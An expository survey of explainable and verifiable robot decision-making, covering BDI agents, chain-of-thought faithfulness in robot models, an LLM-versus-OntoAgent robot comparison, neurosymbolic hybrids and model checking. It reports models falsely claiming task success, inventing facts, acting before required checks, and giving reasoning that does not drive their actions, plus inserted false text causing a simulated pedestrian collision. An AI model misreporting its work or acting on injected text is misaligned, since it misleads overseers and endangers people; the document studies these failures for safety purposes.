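In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) accused his own field of overlooking this problem. He objected to programmers who name parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Ireson-Paine summarises the point by saying that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott suggests calling the main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it still deserves a name like "UNDERSTAND".

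The same objection applies to a log entry such as "intention: inspect waypoint 7", since the label is not evidence of what the data structure does. But an engineer can test the label by changing only the stored state and checking whether the agent's action changes as the label implies.

The simulated rover's three-rule agent passes easily. If an engineer changes the reading at waypoint 6 from green to red, the agent heads for the exit instead of waypoint 7. Renaming the reading to "G0034" throughout the program has no effect.

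In a fuller BDI agent, the engineer can delete the intention to inspect waypoint 7, and the agent should choose again on its next cycle. But if the path planner already has the command to drive to waypoint 7, the robot may keep driving until something sends a stop command. A forecast based on the intention store would then mispredict the robot's movement, even though it was right about the agent's intentions.

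### Robots that write before they move

Some recent vision-language-action models generate a few sentences, called a *chain of thought*, before the robot moves. An example is "The gripper is holding the bowl and should now place it on the plate." The network then computes the robot's movements from the camera images, the instruction and this text. The text can therefore influence the movements, but the network can also compute them from the images without using the text.

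A robot can move incorrectly even when its written plan is correct. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm. Its written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

Agreement between text and movement also does not show that the text caused the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a network can compute its action without using the text and still generate a matching justification. The two must agree if the text determines the action, but they can also agree because both depend on the same image.

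Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a clear example of this in ORION, a driving model that they tested in a simulator. Its text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. The team then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. They compared its effect with that of two meaningless texts:

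| Inserted text | Steps at which ORION planned to travel less far | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

Changing the text changed the driving, so ORION would have passed a careless version of the test. But the effect did not depend on the text's meaning. An instruction to accelerate even made ORION brake more. A good test therefore needs a prediction about the direction of the change and a comparison with nonsense text. It also needs a check that inserting text does not itself disturb the model. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by reinserting each model's own text, which changed nothing.

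Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model, showed the opposite pattern. When it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane, its text agreed with its driving only 13% of the time, largely because it slowed to a crawl early while its text continued to call for braking. Yet the meaning of the text clearly affected its driving. A false report of a car, inserted into its text on an empty road, made it travel 20.1 metres less than usual over 5.9 seconds. Text about a clear road made it plan to go slightly further.

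This influence can be dangerous. The team placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the same text had no effect. The model seems to follow its text when the images are less striking, so an inspector would need to consider both the text and how strongly the images affect the model. The simulator may exaggerate the effect, because Alpamayo's developers trained the model on real-world data.

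Training seems to affect how much a model's text influences its actions. Alpamayo 1.5, which had extra training to align its text with its actions, reacted three to five times more strongly to inserted text than the earlier Alpamayo R1. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cut a robot's reasoning short at different points and measured how far its action shifted. Removing all the reasoning caused only a small shift, probably because the original model already worked without any.

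### Two verdicts on one robot

Two teams tested DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm, and their results seem to conflict. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release an object with what the arm's fingers did over the next ten steps. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. This measure is somewhat harsh, because an arm still approaching a bowl does not need to close its fingers yet.

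The team also replaced the reasoning text, and those results are harder to explain away. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% of 100 episodes with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded in 91% when the team reversed the stated actions, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". None of the differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

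Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the images don't show which task the robot has to do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the robot | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
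| Object names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction and inserted | 59.3% |

Here the text clearly mattered, since inserting the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points even though the instruction was still wrong. But success was still 38 points from the normal rate, and the team had predicted before the experiment that the gap would be only 5 to 15 points.

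Both results make sense if DeepThinkVLA's reasoning helps it choose an object but does little to control when its fingers open and close. The choice of object depends less on the reasoning when the scene already suggests the task. In three other sets of tasks, swapping names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. An inspector could therefore use the reasoning text as a clue to what the arm will reach for, but not to what its fingers will do next.

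In language models without bodies, the reliability of written reasoning also depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, in which hints that the models never mentioned in their reasoning shifted their answers by up to 36%. Trinh and colleagues, however, cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who studied text tasks that models cannot solve without writing out their reasoning. Inserting a wrong step into that reasoning changed the final answer accordingly. Written reasoning is thus a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without it than when the task is easy enough to solve in other ways.

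### Making the words count

Correcting a robot's reasoning improves its behaviour only if the robot acts on that reasoning. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to spot reasoning that was going wrong and make it more accurate. On 300 difficult driving clips, this cut Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. With DeepThinkVLA, the same method raised accuracy from 69.3% to 90.2% on statements about whether the robot's hand was holding something, but the success rate stayed at about 78%.

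Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection during training by rewarding a driving model when its description of the scene, justification, chosen manoeuvre and planned path all agreed. On roads in Germany, 61.4% of the model's decisions were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The planned paths became slightly less accurate.

They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two scenes, which is weak evidence of an improvement. In one scene, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

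Wu and colleagues added a check before the robot moves, without changing the network. Their system generates several possible movements, simulates the result of each, and uses a vision-language model to pick the movement whose result best matches the written plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. It also makes the plan a cause of the robot's behaviour whatever happens inside the network, because a different plan would lead the system to pick a different movement. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and a robot in a real store has no perfect simulation of that store.

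### Reading an explanation off the log

A robot can also use its stored states to explain what it has already done. In the design by Luckcuck and colleagues, all information passes through a *central executive*, which consists of the BDI agent and the explainer. Other components may exchange data directly as long as the central executive gets a copy. The log of the rover's detour might contain these entries:

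1. The agent adopts the plan "go to B".
2. The laser scanner detects an object ahead.
3. The agent adds the belief "obstacle between A and B".
4. The rule against collisions rules out the plan "go to B".
5. The agent adopts the plan "go to C" and sends the command to the path planner.

When an operator asks "Why did you go to C?", the explainer starts at entry 5 and works backwards to the event that triggered the plan. People usually want to know why the robot went to C instead of B, so the answer also needs entry 4, where the agent gave up on B. The explainer can attach the scanner data from entry 2 so the operator can check whether there was an obstacle.

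The log can't be used to answer "Why can't you go to X?" because the rover has never tried to go there. For such questions, Luckcuck and colleagues propose a dry run in which the explainer finds the plan for going to X and triggers the agent's reasoning to see what prevents the agent from selecting it. Standard agents would probably need to be modified to do this. The dry run must also not send commands to the wheels, or the inspector's question could start the movement she is worried about. Engineers could run many such checks in simulation before connecting the agent to a robot.

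A dry run can also test whether an agent's stored states cause its behaviour. An inspector can change a reading from green to red in a copy of the agent's memory and see which plan the agent would choose, without moving the real rover. The result applies only to the beliefs and rules in the copy, so the agent might choose a different plan if it had a new map.

The explanation can also cover only information that reaches the central executive. If a separate safety circuit stops the wheels without reporting it, the log may show that the rover was still heading for C. If a language model rewrites the log entries in friendlier English, someone has to check that it hasn't added a reason that wasn't used in the decision.

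### What operators need to see

According to Hildebrandt, Endsley's later work on teams of people and AI distinguishes *transparency*, which lets people see a system's state while they are working with it, from *explainability*, which helps them understand its behaviour afterwards. The researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues divide transparency into three levels. For the rover that detects a worker walking backwards towards its route, a display could show the following:

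- *Level 1, perception:* a person is 1.5 metres ahead and moving towards the route.
- *Level 2, reasoning:* the rover is waiting because the rule about people takes priority over the schedule.
- *Level 3, projection and plans:* their paths would have crossed in 3 seconds, and the rover will continue to waypoint 7 when the aisle is clear.

More information can help operators catch mistakes, but it also takes time to read and may make a bad recommendation more convincing. An experiment can separate these effects only if it includes some wrong recommendations. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Operators who accept them all make 80 correct decisions. If a display helps them reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones but also leads them to reject 5 right ones, they make 85. A display that only makes the robot sound more confident would leave them at 80 but might well raise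 their trust, so a questionnaire about trust could rate it above the display that improved their decisions.

Hildebrandt warns that an inaccurate adviser can make operators perform worse than they would alone, because people tend to defer to automated advice. If the operators would have made 85 correct decisions on their own, they would make only 80 by accepting every recommendation.

People's preferences among explanations also do not show which explanations help them predict a robot. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action. For some actions, it was more helpful to mention the conditions that made them possible. The researchers who ran the larger study suspected that people might have liked the goal-based explanations because these were longer and more detailed.

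Some designers want explanations to persuade as well as inform. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable Socially Assistive Robots*, D'Arco, Raggioli and colleagues propose a robot that advises patients on their diet after surgery. A logic program would reject meals that break the doctor's rules, and a language model would explain the robot's reasoning aloud. They expect this to increase trust and help patients keep to the diet. But since the language model would not decide which meals to reject, it could give a patient a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the rejection.

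### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A worker in an aisle may have no time to read a display, but she can see how the rover moves. Roboticists call a movement *legible* if it lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. The most legible path is sometimes not the shortest.

For example, suppose the rover is at one end of an open area. Waypoints 7 and 12 are 10 metres ahead, with 7 one metre left of the centre line and 12 one metre right of it. If the rover drives straight to 7, it will be only 20 cm left of the centre line after 2 metres of forward travel, and the worker may not notice. If it moves the whole metre left during those first 2 metres and then drives straight ahead, its destination will be much clearer. This route is only about 19 cm longer, which adds less than half a second at the rover's usual speed.

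Legible movement avoids one problem with written plans, because the worker is watching the action itself rather than a separate description of it. But she can't tell from the movement why the rover is making the trip or what would make it turn back. A worker who already knows the rover is going to 7 may expect it to drive straight there and find the early swerve odd. The swerve could also take it too close to a drum, so the distance rules have to take priority.

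### Readable but still surprising

Even if every stored state causes exactly what its label suggests, people may not be able to work out the consequences. Dennett noted that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict by following the program. The designers had access to every instruction, but there were too many to trace.

The drum store also has many possible states. Each of its 12 waypoints can have no reading or a green, orange or red one, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. With 12 possible positions for the rover, there are about 201 million states. A person can easily predict the next step from any one of them but can't check them all.

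Adding a second rover can produce behaviour that is hard to foresee from either rover's rules alone. Suppose both rovers follow the rule "if another rover is blocking the aisle, back out, wait ten seconds and try again". If they meet in the middle, both back out, wait and meet again, possibly until their batteries run low. Their logs would be accurate and each step would be easy to predict, but someone who wrote the rule with one rover in mind would probably not expect the loop.

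Prediction gets harder still when agents also form beliefs about one another. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) studied groups of people and robots with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, where chance also affects what happens. They proved that checking statements about such a group is, in general, *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. This is because an agent's beliefs and goals can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the possible histories branch without limit. With certain restrictions on the agents and the statements, the problem becomes solvable, sometimes efficiently. The difficulty doesn't arise for a lone rover with 12 waypoints and no beliefs about what others believe.

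## Explicit reasoning compared with language models on the same robot

Stored beliefs and rules can make an agent easier to predict, but engineers also want to know whether it makes better decisions with them than with a language model. Comparing two finished robots rarely answers this, because the robots also differ in their sensors, bodies and tasks. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* by using one robot and replacing only the part that reasons.

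### A robot with an interchangeable reasoner

The HARMONIC architecture has two layers. The *tactical layer* controls movement and reacts to immediate dangers, and keeps running however long the other layer takes to respond. The *strategic layer* interprets what people say, makes plans and issues commands such as "search the stores for a thermostat". Any program that accepts the robot's perception data and returns commands in the right format can serve as the strategic layer.

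The team's own strategic layer is OntoAgent, a cognitive architecture that reasons over knowledge people wrote for it. Its *ontology* describes the things in its domain and how they relate, including what can make an engine overheat. Its *scripts* are plan templates with preconditions. It also has a memory of past events and a situation model, which it updates as people speak and sensor data arrives. Before each step of a plan, OntoAgent checks the step's preconditions against the situation model. If something is missing, it looks for a plan to fill the gap, such as asking a teammate.

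In the test scenario, the robot helps a ship's mechanic called Daniel:

1. Daniel reports that the engine is overheating. OntoAgent searches its ontology and finds two possible causes, an obstructed pipe and a faulty thermostat, which it rates as equally likely.
2. It searches the service log and finds that the thermostat is old enough to need replacing.
3. Daniel asks for a new one. The script for fetching requires a description of the object, and the situation model has none, so the robot asks Daniel what the thermostat looks like.
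4. The robot can drive to the stores using either of two commands. With SEARCH, the tactical layer looks for the object on the way and stops when it detects it. With WAYPOINT, the strategic layer has to notice the object and send a stop command, by which time the robot has driven past. OntoAgent's script records this difference, so it chooses SEARCH.
5. The robot finds the thermostat, picks it up and brings it to Daniel.

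### Sixty trials

Six language models then replaced OntoAgent: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. They had the same commands, with descriptions that explained how SEARCH differs from WAYPOINT. In half the trials, the models had only the knowledge from their training. In the other half, they could also call up OntoAgent's procedures, which the team had written in plain English. These required the robot to know an object's features and location before moving. Each model had five trials in each condition, for a total of 60.

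| Measure | OntoAgent | Models without procedures | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before opening the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial during diagnosis | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

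The procedures improved results on every measure except invented facts, where the small difference was not statistically significant. They also raised the share of trials in which a model expressed uncertainty about its diagnosis from 43% to 93%. Because the models sounded more careful without inventing significantly fewer facts, Daniel would be wrong to take the cautious wording as a sign of accuracy.

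Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetching procedure in 80% of its trials and the diagnosis procedure every time, but it never followed either one.

The models chose WAYPOINT in 15 trials, and none recovered to complete the task. In seven of these trials the robot repeated the same behaviour in a loop, and in four the model reported success without having found the thermostat.

### Is the fault architectural?

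Oruganti and colleagues argue that the remaining failures must come from how language models reason, because models that could read the procedures did not lack the knowledge. They don't expect larger models or better prompts to fix this, and they want a cognitive architecture to keep the authority to decide.

The table makes OntoAgent look better than the experiment justifies. The team used OntoAgent's own run through the scenario as the standard of correct behaviour, so it was bound to score perfectly. It chose SEARCH because its script already contained the reason for doing so. It also suggested causes before opening the log, and the language models lost marks for opening the log first. But a mechanic who reads the log first is not obviously wrong, especially when the log is what points to the thermostat. The comparison therefore measures how far the models departed from OntoAgent, not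 how often OntoAgent would succeed on a problem it had not been prepared for. If the cause had been missing from its ontology, a language model might well have done better.

The results are also hard to explain by a fault common to all language models. Plain-text procedures raised completed tasks from 14 to 25 out of 30. With the procedures, two models stopped inventing features, while two others did not improve on this measure. Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, improved the most, and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve. All six models ran in the same software, so differences between models account for at least part of the problem. GPT-5 Mini improved without calling up either procedure, which suggests that the two conditions differed in more than the text of the procedures.

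Acting early often did no harm in this scenario. With procedures, the models acted early in 18 trials and completed the task in 25, so they did both in at least 13. Guessing what a thermostat looks like works if the first one the robot finds is the right one. In a store with two kinds of thermostat, the same guess could leave Daniel with one that doesn't fit the engine. One scenario can't show how often that would happen, as the team acknowledges.

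A narrower version of their claim holds despite these objections. OntoAgent's program runs the precondition check before every step, while the software around the language models never runs it, so the check takes place only if the model happens to do it. That is a difference in architecture, but engineers could remove it without replacing the language model, by having the software refuse SEARCH until it has a description of the object from Daniel or a sensor. Oruganti and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that such additions rebuild piece by piece what a cognitive architecture already provides, and that it is unclear whether the result would be simpler or easier to certify.

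Agents also act on missing information in settings other than this ship. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 30 on tasks in everyday apps. The agent had acted before obtaining a fact it needed in eight of the household failures and 11 of the app failures. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work by Kirmayr and colleagues in which leading models had a consistent success rate below 50% on ambiguous requests because they acted too early. It also cites Tang and colleagues, who found that agents often name a risk and then act anyway.

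### Newer models and other contests

The language models in the HARMONIC trials are already out of date, and planning is one of the abilities that have improved fastest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language that lists each possible action with its preconditions and effects. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

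The planners kept a clear lead in some areas. They solved between 28 and 34 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. They also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of chips. Each language model had a complete and correct list of the rules, so these problems did not test whether it would notice a missing fact. A separate program checked every plan, because a language model can produce an invalid one without warning.

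*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared six ways of prompting and three agent architectures across four models, in 1,800 episodes. Success varied more between models than between prompts or architectures, which counts against the idea that the choice of model hardly matters. But the architectures were arrangements of language models, so the result doesn't show how a symbolic reasoner like OntoAgent would have compared.

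The newer models follow instructions on robots far better than they handle objects. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connected simulated robots to Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, where leading specialised robot models scored 63% to 66%. All four scored zero on stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grasp the rim. None of the benchmark's four categories measures whether a model asks a person for missing information, so the scores do not show whether the newer models would still set off without asking Daniel.

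Differences in physical skill can also distort a comparison that seems to test reasoning. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that controlled a simulated arm playing Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a tower one block at a time and never puts a larger block on a smaller one. One system was π0, a vision-language-action model that the team trained further on the game. The other combined a symbolic planner with small learned skills for picking up and placing blocks.

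| Task | Planner with learned skills | π0 playing alone | π0 with perfect plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Reliable block-moving, rather than better planning, could account for most of the three-block result. The game takes seven moves, so a player that succeeds at each move 99% of the time will finish about 93% of games, and one that succeeds 87% of the time will finish about 38%. Those figures are close to the real results. A second version of π0 received the best plan step by step and did not finish a single game, so a plan is of little use when the arm can't move blocks reliably.

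The four-block game gives better evidence for explicit structure. The game needs 15 moves, so with an 87% success rate per move, π0 should have finished about one game in eight. It finished none and seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game. The version that had correct instructions for four blocks did the same. The planner could work out a new sequence from the same rules. The planner's system took 34 minutes to train, compared with about 40 hours for π0, and used about one-eightieth of the energy.

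A language model can also run a cognitive architecture without a symbolic reasoner. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave a language model a scratchpad, a memory of past tasks and a simulated household robot. Asked to swap a mug and a cube, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 runs, while three other models succeeded in 44% to 76%. Claude often took 30 to 150 seconds to respond, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

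All three weaker models sometimes reported success after failing, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time. The architecture stored these reports in its memory as experience, so the agent could rely on false beliefs in its next attempt. The team proposes an outside check on each report before the system stores it.

### A check that works most of the time

Oruganti and colleagues also make a safety argument that applies whatever the cause of the fault. They write that a system that checks preconditions in 60% of trials "is not 60% safe", because its failures are unpredictable. In their own results, the models with procedures checked first in only 40% of trials and acted early in the other 60%.

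The argument is good, and the small number of trials strengthens it. A model that invented no features in its five trials with procedures could still fail almost half the time. If it fails with probability p, it will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for five trials is still about 5% when p is 45%. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need about 3,000 clean trials. These would cover only that scenario, and testers would have to start again when the company updated the model.

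Certifiers therefore have good reason to reject a safety check that a language model might skip, but less reason to reject a language model whose proposals must all pass a check in ordinary software. OntoAgent's determinism is useful here because a test of one situation will give the same result when repeated. However, if the agent's script contains a wrong precondition, it will make the same mistake every time.

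### Letting the language model propose

Several recent designs divide the work this way. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model first explores a simulated home and suggests facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge. A controller records an object's location only if several views or a successful interaction support the suggestion. The language model then writes a plan, while a symbolic action model blocks every word that could not lead to an action whose preconditions hold. A search program compares the remaining plans.

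In the example of Daniel's thermostat, suppose the language model gives a probability of 70% to "fetch the thermostat", 20% to "ask Daniel what it looks like" and 10% to "read the log". If fetching requires a description and the recorded facts include none, the action model blocks the first option by setting its probability to zero, however high it was, so the robot can't set off early. The other two options keep their proportions and rise to 67% and 33%.

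The team tested three sizes of an open model, Qwen3.5, on two sets of household tasks. They also tried Google's Gemini-3-Flash without the symbolic parts:

| Model | VirtualHome, alone | VirtualHome, hybrid | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 10.0% | 99.5% | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 62.5% | 99.0% | 26.9% | 95.5% |
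| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | not tested | 50.8% | not tested |

The smallest hybrid beat every model that worked alone, including Gemini-3-Flash. The hybrid's gain shrinks as the models get stronger, and a 2026 frontier model might reduce it further. Blocking invalid actions was not enough by itself. A robot can repeatedly open and close the same cupboard without breaking a rule, so it also needs guidance towards the goal. On ALFWorld, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 32.3% of tasks with blocking alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both.

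This design guarantees that a robot can carry out every step of its plan if the action model is correct and the robot has identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures were errors in identifying objects, such as when the vision-language model failed to detect a fork that blended into a tabletop. The hybrid also fixes its complete plan before it starts, which suits a quiet kitchen better than an aisle where people walk.

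Engineers have used a similar division of work for a Mars rover. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The two drives covered 210 and 246 metres. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made only minor changes, such as splitting the route more precisely in one place where ground-level images showed sand ripples that Claude had not seen. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. It depends on an excellent simulator, experienced reviewers and enough time to use both, and a robot has none of these when someone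 steps in front of it.

How much a check contributes depends on what it covers. The software that Huang and colleagues used rejects movements the arm can't perform and sends the reasons back to the language model. But most of the manipulation failures came from a poor understanding of how to handle the objects, such as where to hold a pot, and the check accepts a bad grip if the arm can perform it.

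Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, added a symbolic component that turns an instruction into a list of steps and tracks which one the robot has reached. Together with extra training, this raised success on a real robot from 40% to 60%. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes the arrangement Oruganti and colleagues favour, in which a Soar agent makes the decisions and a language model translates speech and supplies common-sense knowledge.

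Reversing the roles has worked less well so far. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a trained robot model proposed arm movements and a language model supervised it. The pair usually did worse than the robot model alone. Older language models undid most of the robot model's good work, while pairs with the best recent ones came close to its normal score, and those language models helped with tasks it could not do alone. A language model that vetoes sound proposals lowers performance, and its approval is no easier to certify than its plans.

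### Who writes the knowledge?

Somebody had to supply the knowledge in each of these symbolic parts. Shaji and colleagues note that this work has already kept the older cognitive architectures off most robots. OntoAgent needs an ontology of engines and a script for fetching before it can help Daniel, whereas a language model can make a reasonable attempt without either.

After the HARMONIC trials, Oruganti and colleagues judged that writing plain-English procedures for the language models had taken about as much effort and expertise as building the formal knowledge. They count this in OntoAgent's favour, because for the same effort it provides a check that always runs. But they did not time either job, and they already had the formal scripts and knew what the procedures should contain. A shipyard starting from nothing might find it quicker to have a mechanic write two pages of instructions.

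Robots can learn some of the rules. Duggan and colleagues used a planner that derived its rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks, none of which showed Towers of Hanoi. People still had to label the state transitions in those demonstrations, and blocks on three platforms are far simpler than a ship's engine.

Whether building an explicit policy is worthwhile depends on how often the robot repeats the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) compared reusable symbolic policies with an agent that reasons afresh each time it runs a software task. The agent cost 15 to 217 times as much per run, so the policies recovered the cost of building them after about 3 to 27 runs. Robots have additional costs, such as testing the policy on hardware. A rover that patrols the same 12 waypoints every day would still pass 27 runs within a month, whereas a ship's robot may meet a particular engine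 fault only once.

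## Proving properties of an agent's decisions

Engineers who test a robot may need thousands of trials without a failure to show that it rarely skips a safety check. If the robot's decisions come from explicit rules, a computer can sometimes instead check every case the rules allow. This method is called model checking, and researchers have applied it to BDI agents for well over a decade.

### States, runs and properties

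A *state* is everything a program has stored at one moment. For the three-rule agent in the simulated drum store, the state is the rover's position and the readings it has collected. A *run* is a sequence of states the program can go through. When more than one thing could happen next, such as a green, orange or red reading, the runs branch, and a model checker follows every branch.

Suppose the rover starts at waypoint 1, visits all 12 waypoints in order and goes home after any orange or red reading. The first such reading can be either colour and come at any of the 12 waypoints, or there may be none, so there are 25 possible runs. Together they contain only 73 different states. The rules make almost all of the 201 million combinations of readings and positions unreachable.

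The checker also needs a precise statement of what should hold. Engineers usually write it in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- □p, "always p", means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q", means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does become true.

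The operators can be combined. For example, □(red → ◇exit) means that whenever the rover gets a red reading, it later reaches the exit. The checker searches for a run that breaks this property. If it finds one, it prints the run so that engineers can follow it step by step to the fault. If it searches every run and finds none, the property holds in all of them.

A checker can refute a claim that something will eventually happen, which watching a robot can't do because the event might still occur later. A program with a finite number of states can run forever only by repeating some of them, so the checker looks for a loop in which the event never occurs. It would catch the two rovers that keep blocking each other in an aisle.

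### Adding beliefs and intentions

"Red" in that formula could mean that the drum is dangerous or that the rover believes it is. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) argues that engineers should verify properties of the agent's beliefs. They can prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□B ¬bad), and that it never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Because no model captures the whole world, they can't prove that nothing bad will ever happen in it (□¬bad).

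Their property language has operators for the contents of an agent's memory and for what happens around it:

| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | f is the agent's most recent action that changed its surroundings |
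| P f | f holds in the surroundings, which are often simulated |

An engineer can use these to state that if a rescue robot believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them.

This notion of intention is much weaker than Bratman's. It requires a goal and a chosen plan, but does not require the agent to reject conflicting plans. Its advantage is that each operator refers to a data structure in the running program, so a result about "I inspect(7)" is a result about the software. This avoids the gap Rao acknowledged between the BDI logics and working systems.

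The position of the "not" in these formulas matters. A rover that always believes the aisle is clear is different from one that never believes the aisle is blocked, because the latter rover may have a dead scanner and no beliefs about obstacles at all.

BDI programs suit this kind of checking because they make discrete decisions for explicit reasons and leave motor control to other software. The main alternative is a *hybrid automaton*, a single model that combines decisions with equations for continuous movement. To check one, a program has to work out the whole range of positions and speeds possible in each state. Those ranges depend on the previous state, so engineers can't easily check the decisions separately, and the work grows quickly as the decisions become more complicated.

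A BDI agent, by contrast, reasons only about statements. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose thruster fuel pressure reads 65.3. The agent receives either "thruster broken" or nothing, instead of the pressure reading, so the checker has a limited number of cases to try.

### Gwendolen and its checker

Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language designed for verification. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body:

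`trigger : guard ← body`

The guard is the plan's precondition. A drum-store plan might have "a red reading has arrived" as its trigger, "I am at a waypoint" as its guard and "move to the exit" as its body.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the checker for Gwendolen. It runs the agent inside a modified Java system that can save a state, follow one branch, then return and follow another. As *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains, it also recognises states it has already visited and doesn't explore them again. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the code that will run on the robot, whereas many checkers work on a separate model of it. The checking happens before the robot runs, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

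AJPF also needs a substitute for the sensors. Engineers list the statements that could arrive from outside, and the checker tries every combination each time the agent acts. This covers both plausible and implausible sequences, so the result doesn't depend on how the world behaves.

Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when they share a square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could move from an unsearched square to one the robot has already searched.

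The first two assumptions are a version of the claim that the agent's beliefs match the world, which is the second premise of the argument for readable agents. The proof turns this premise into specific claims that sensor engineers can test, but doesn't establish that the premise is true.

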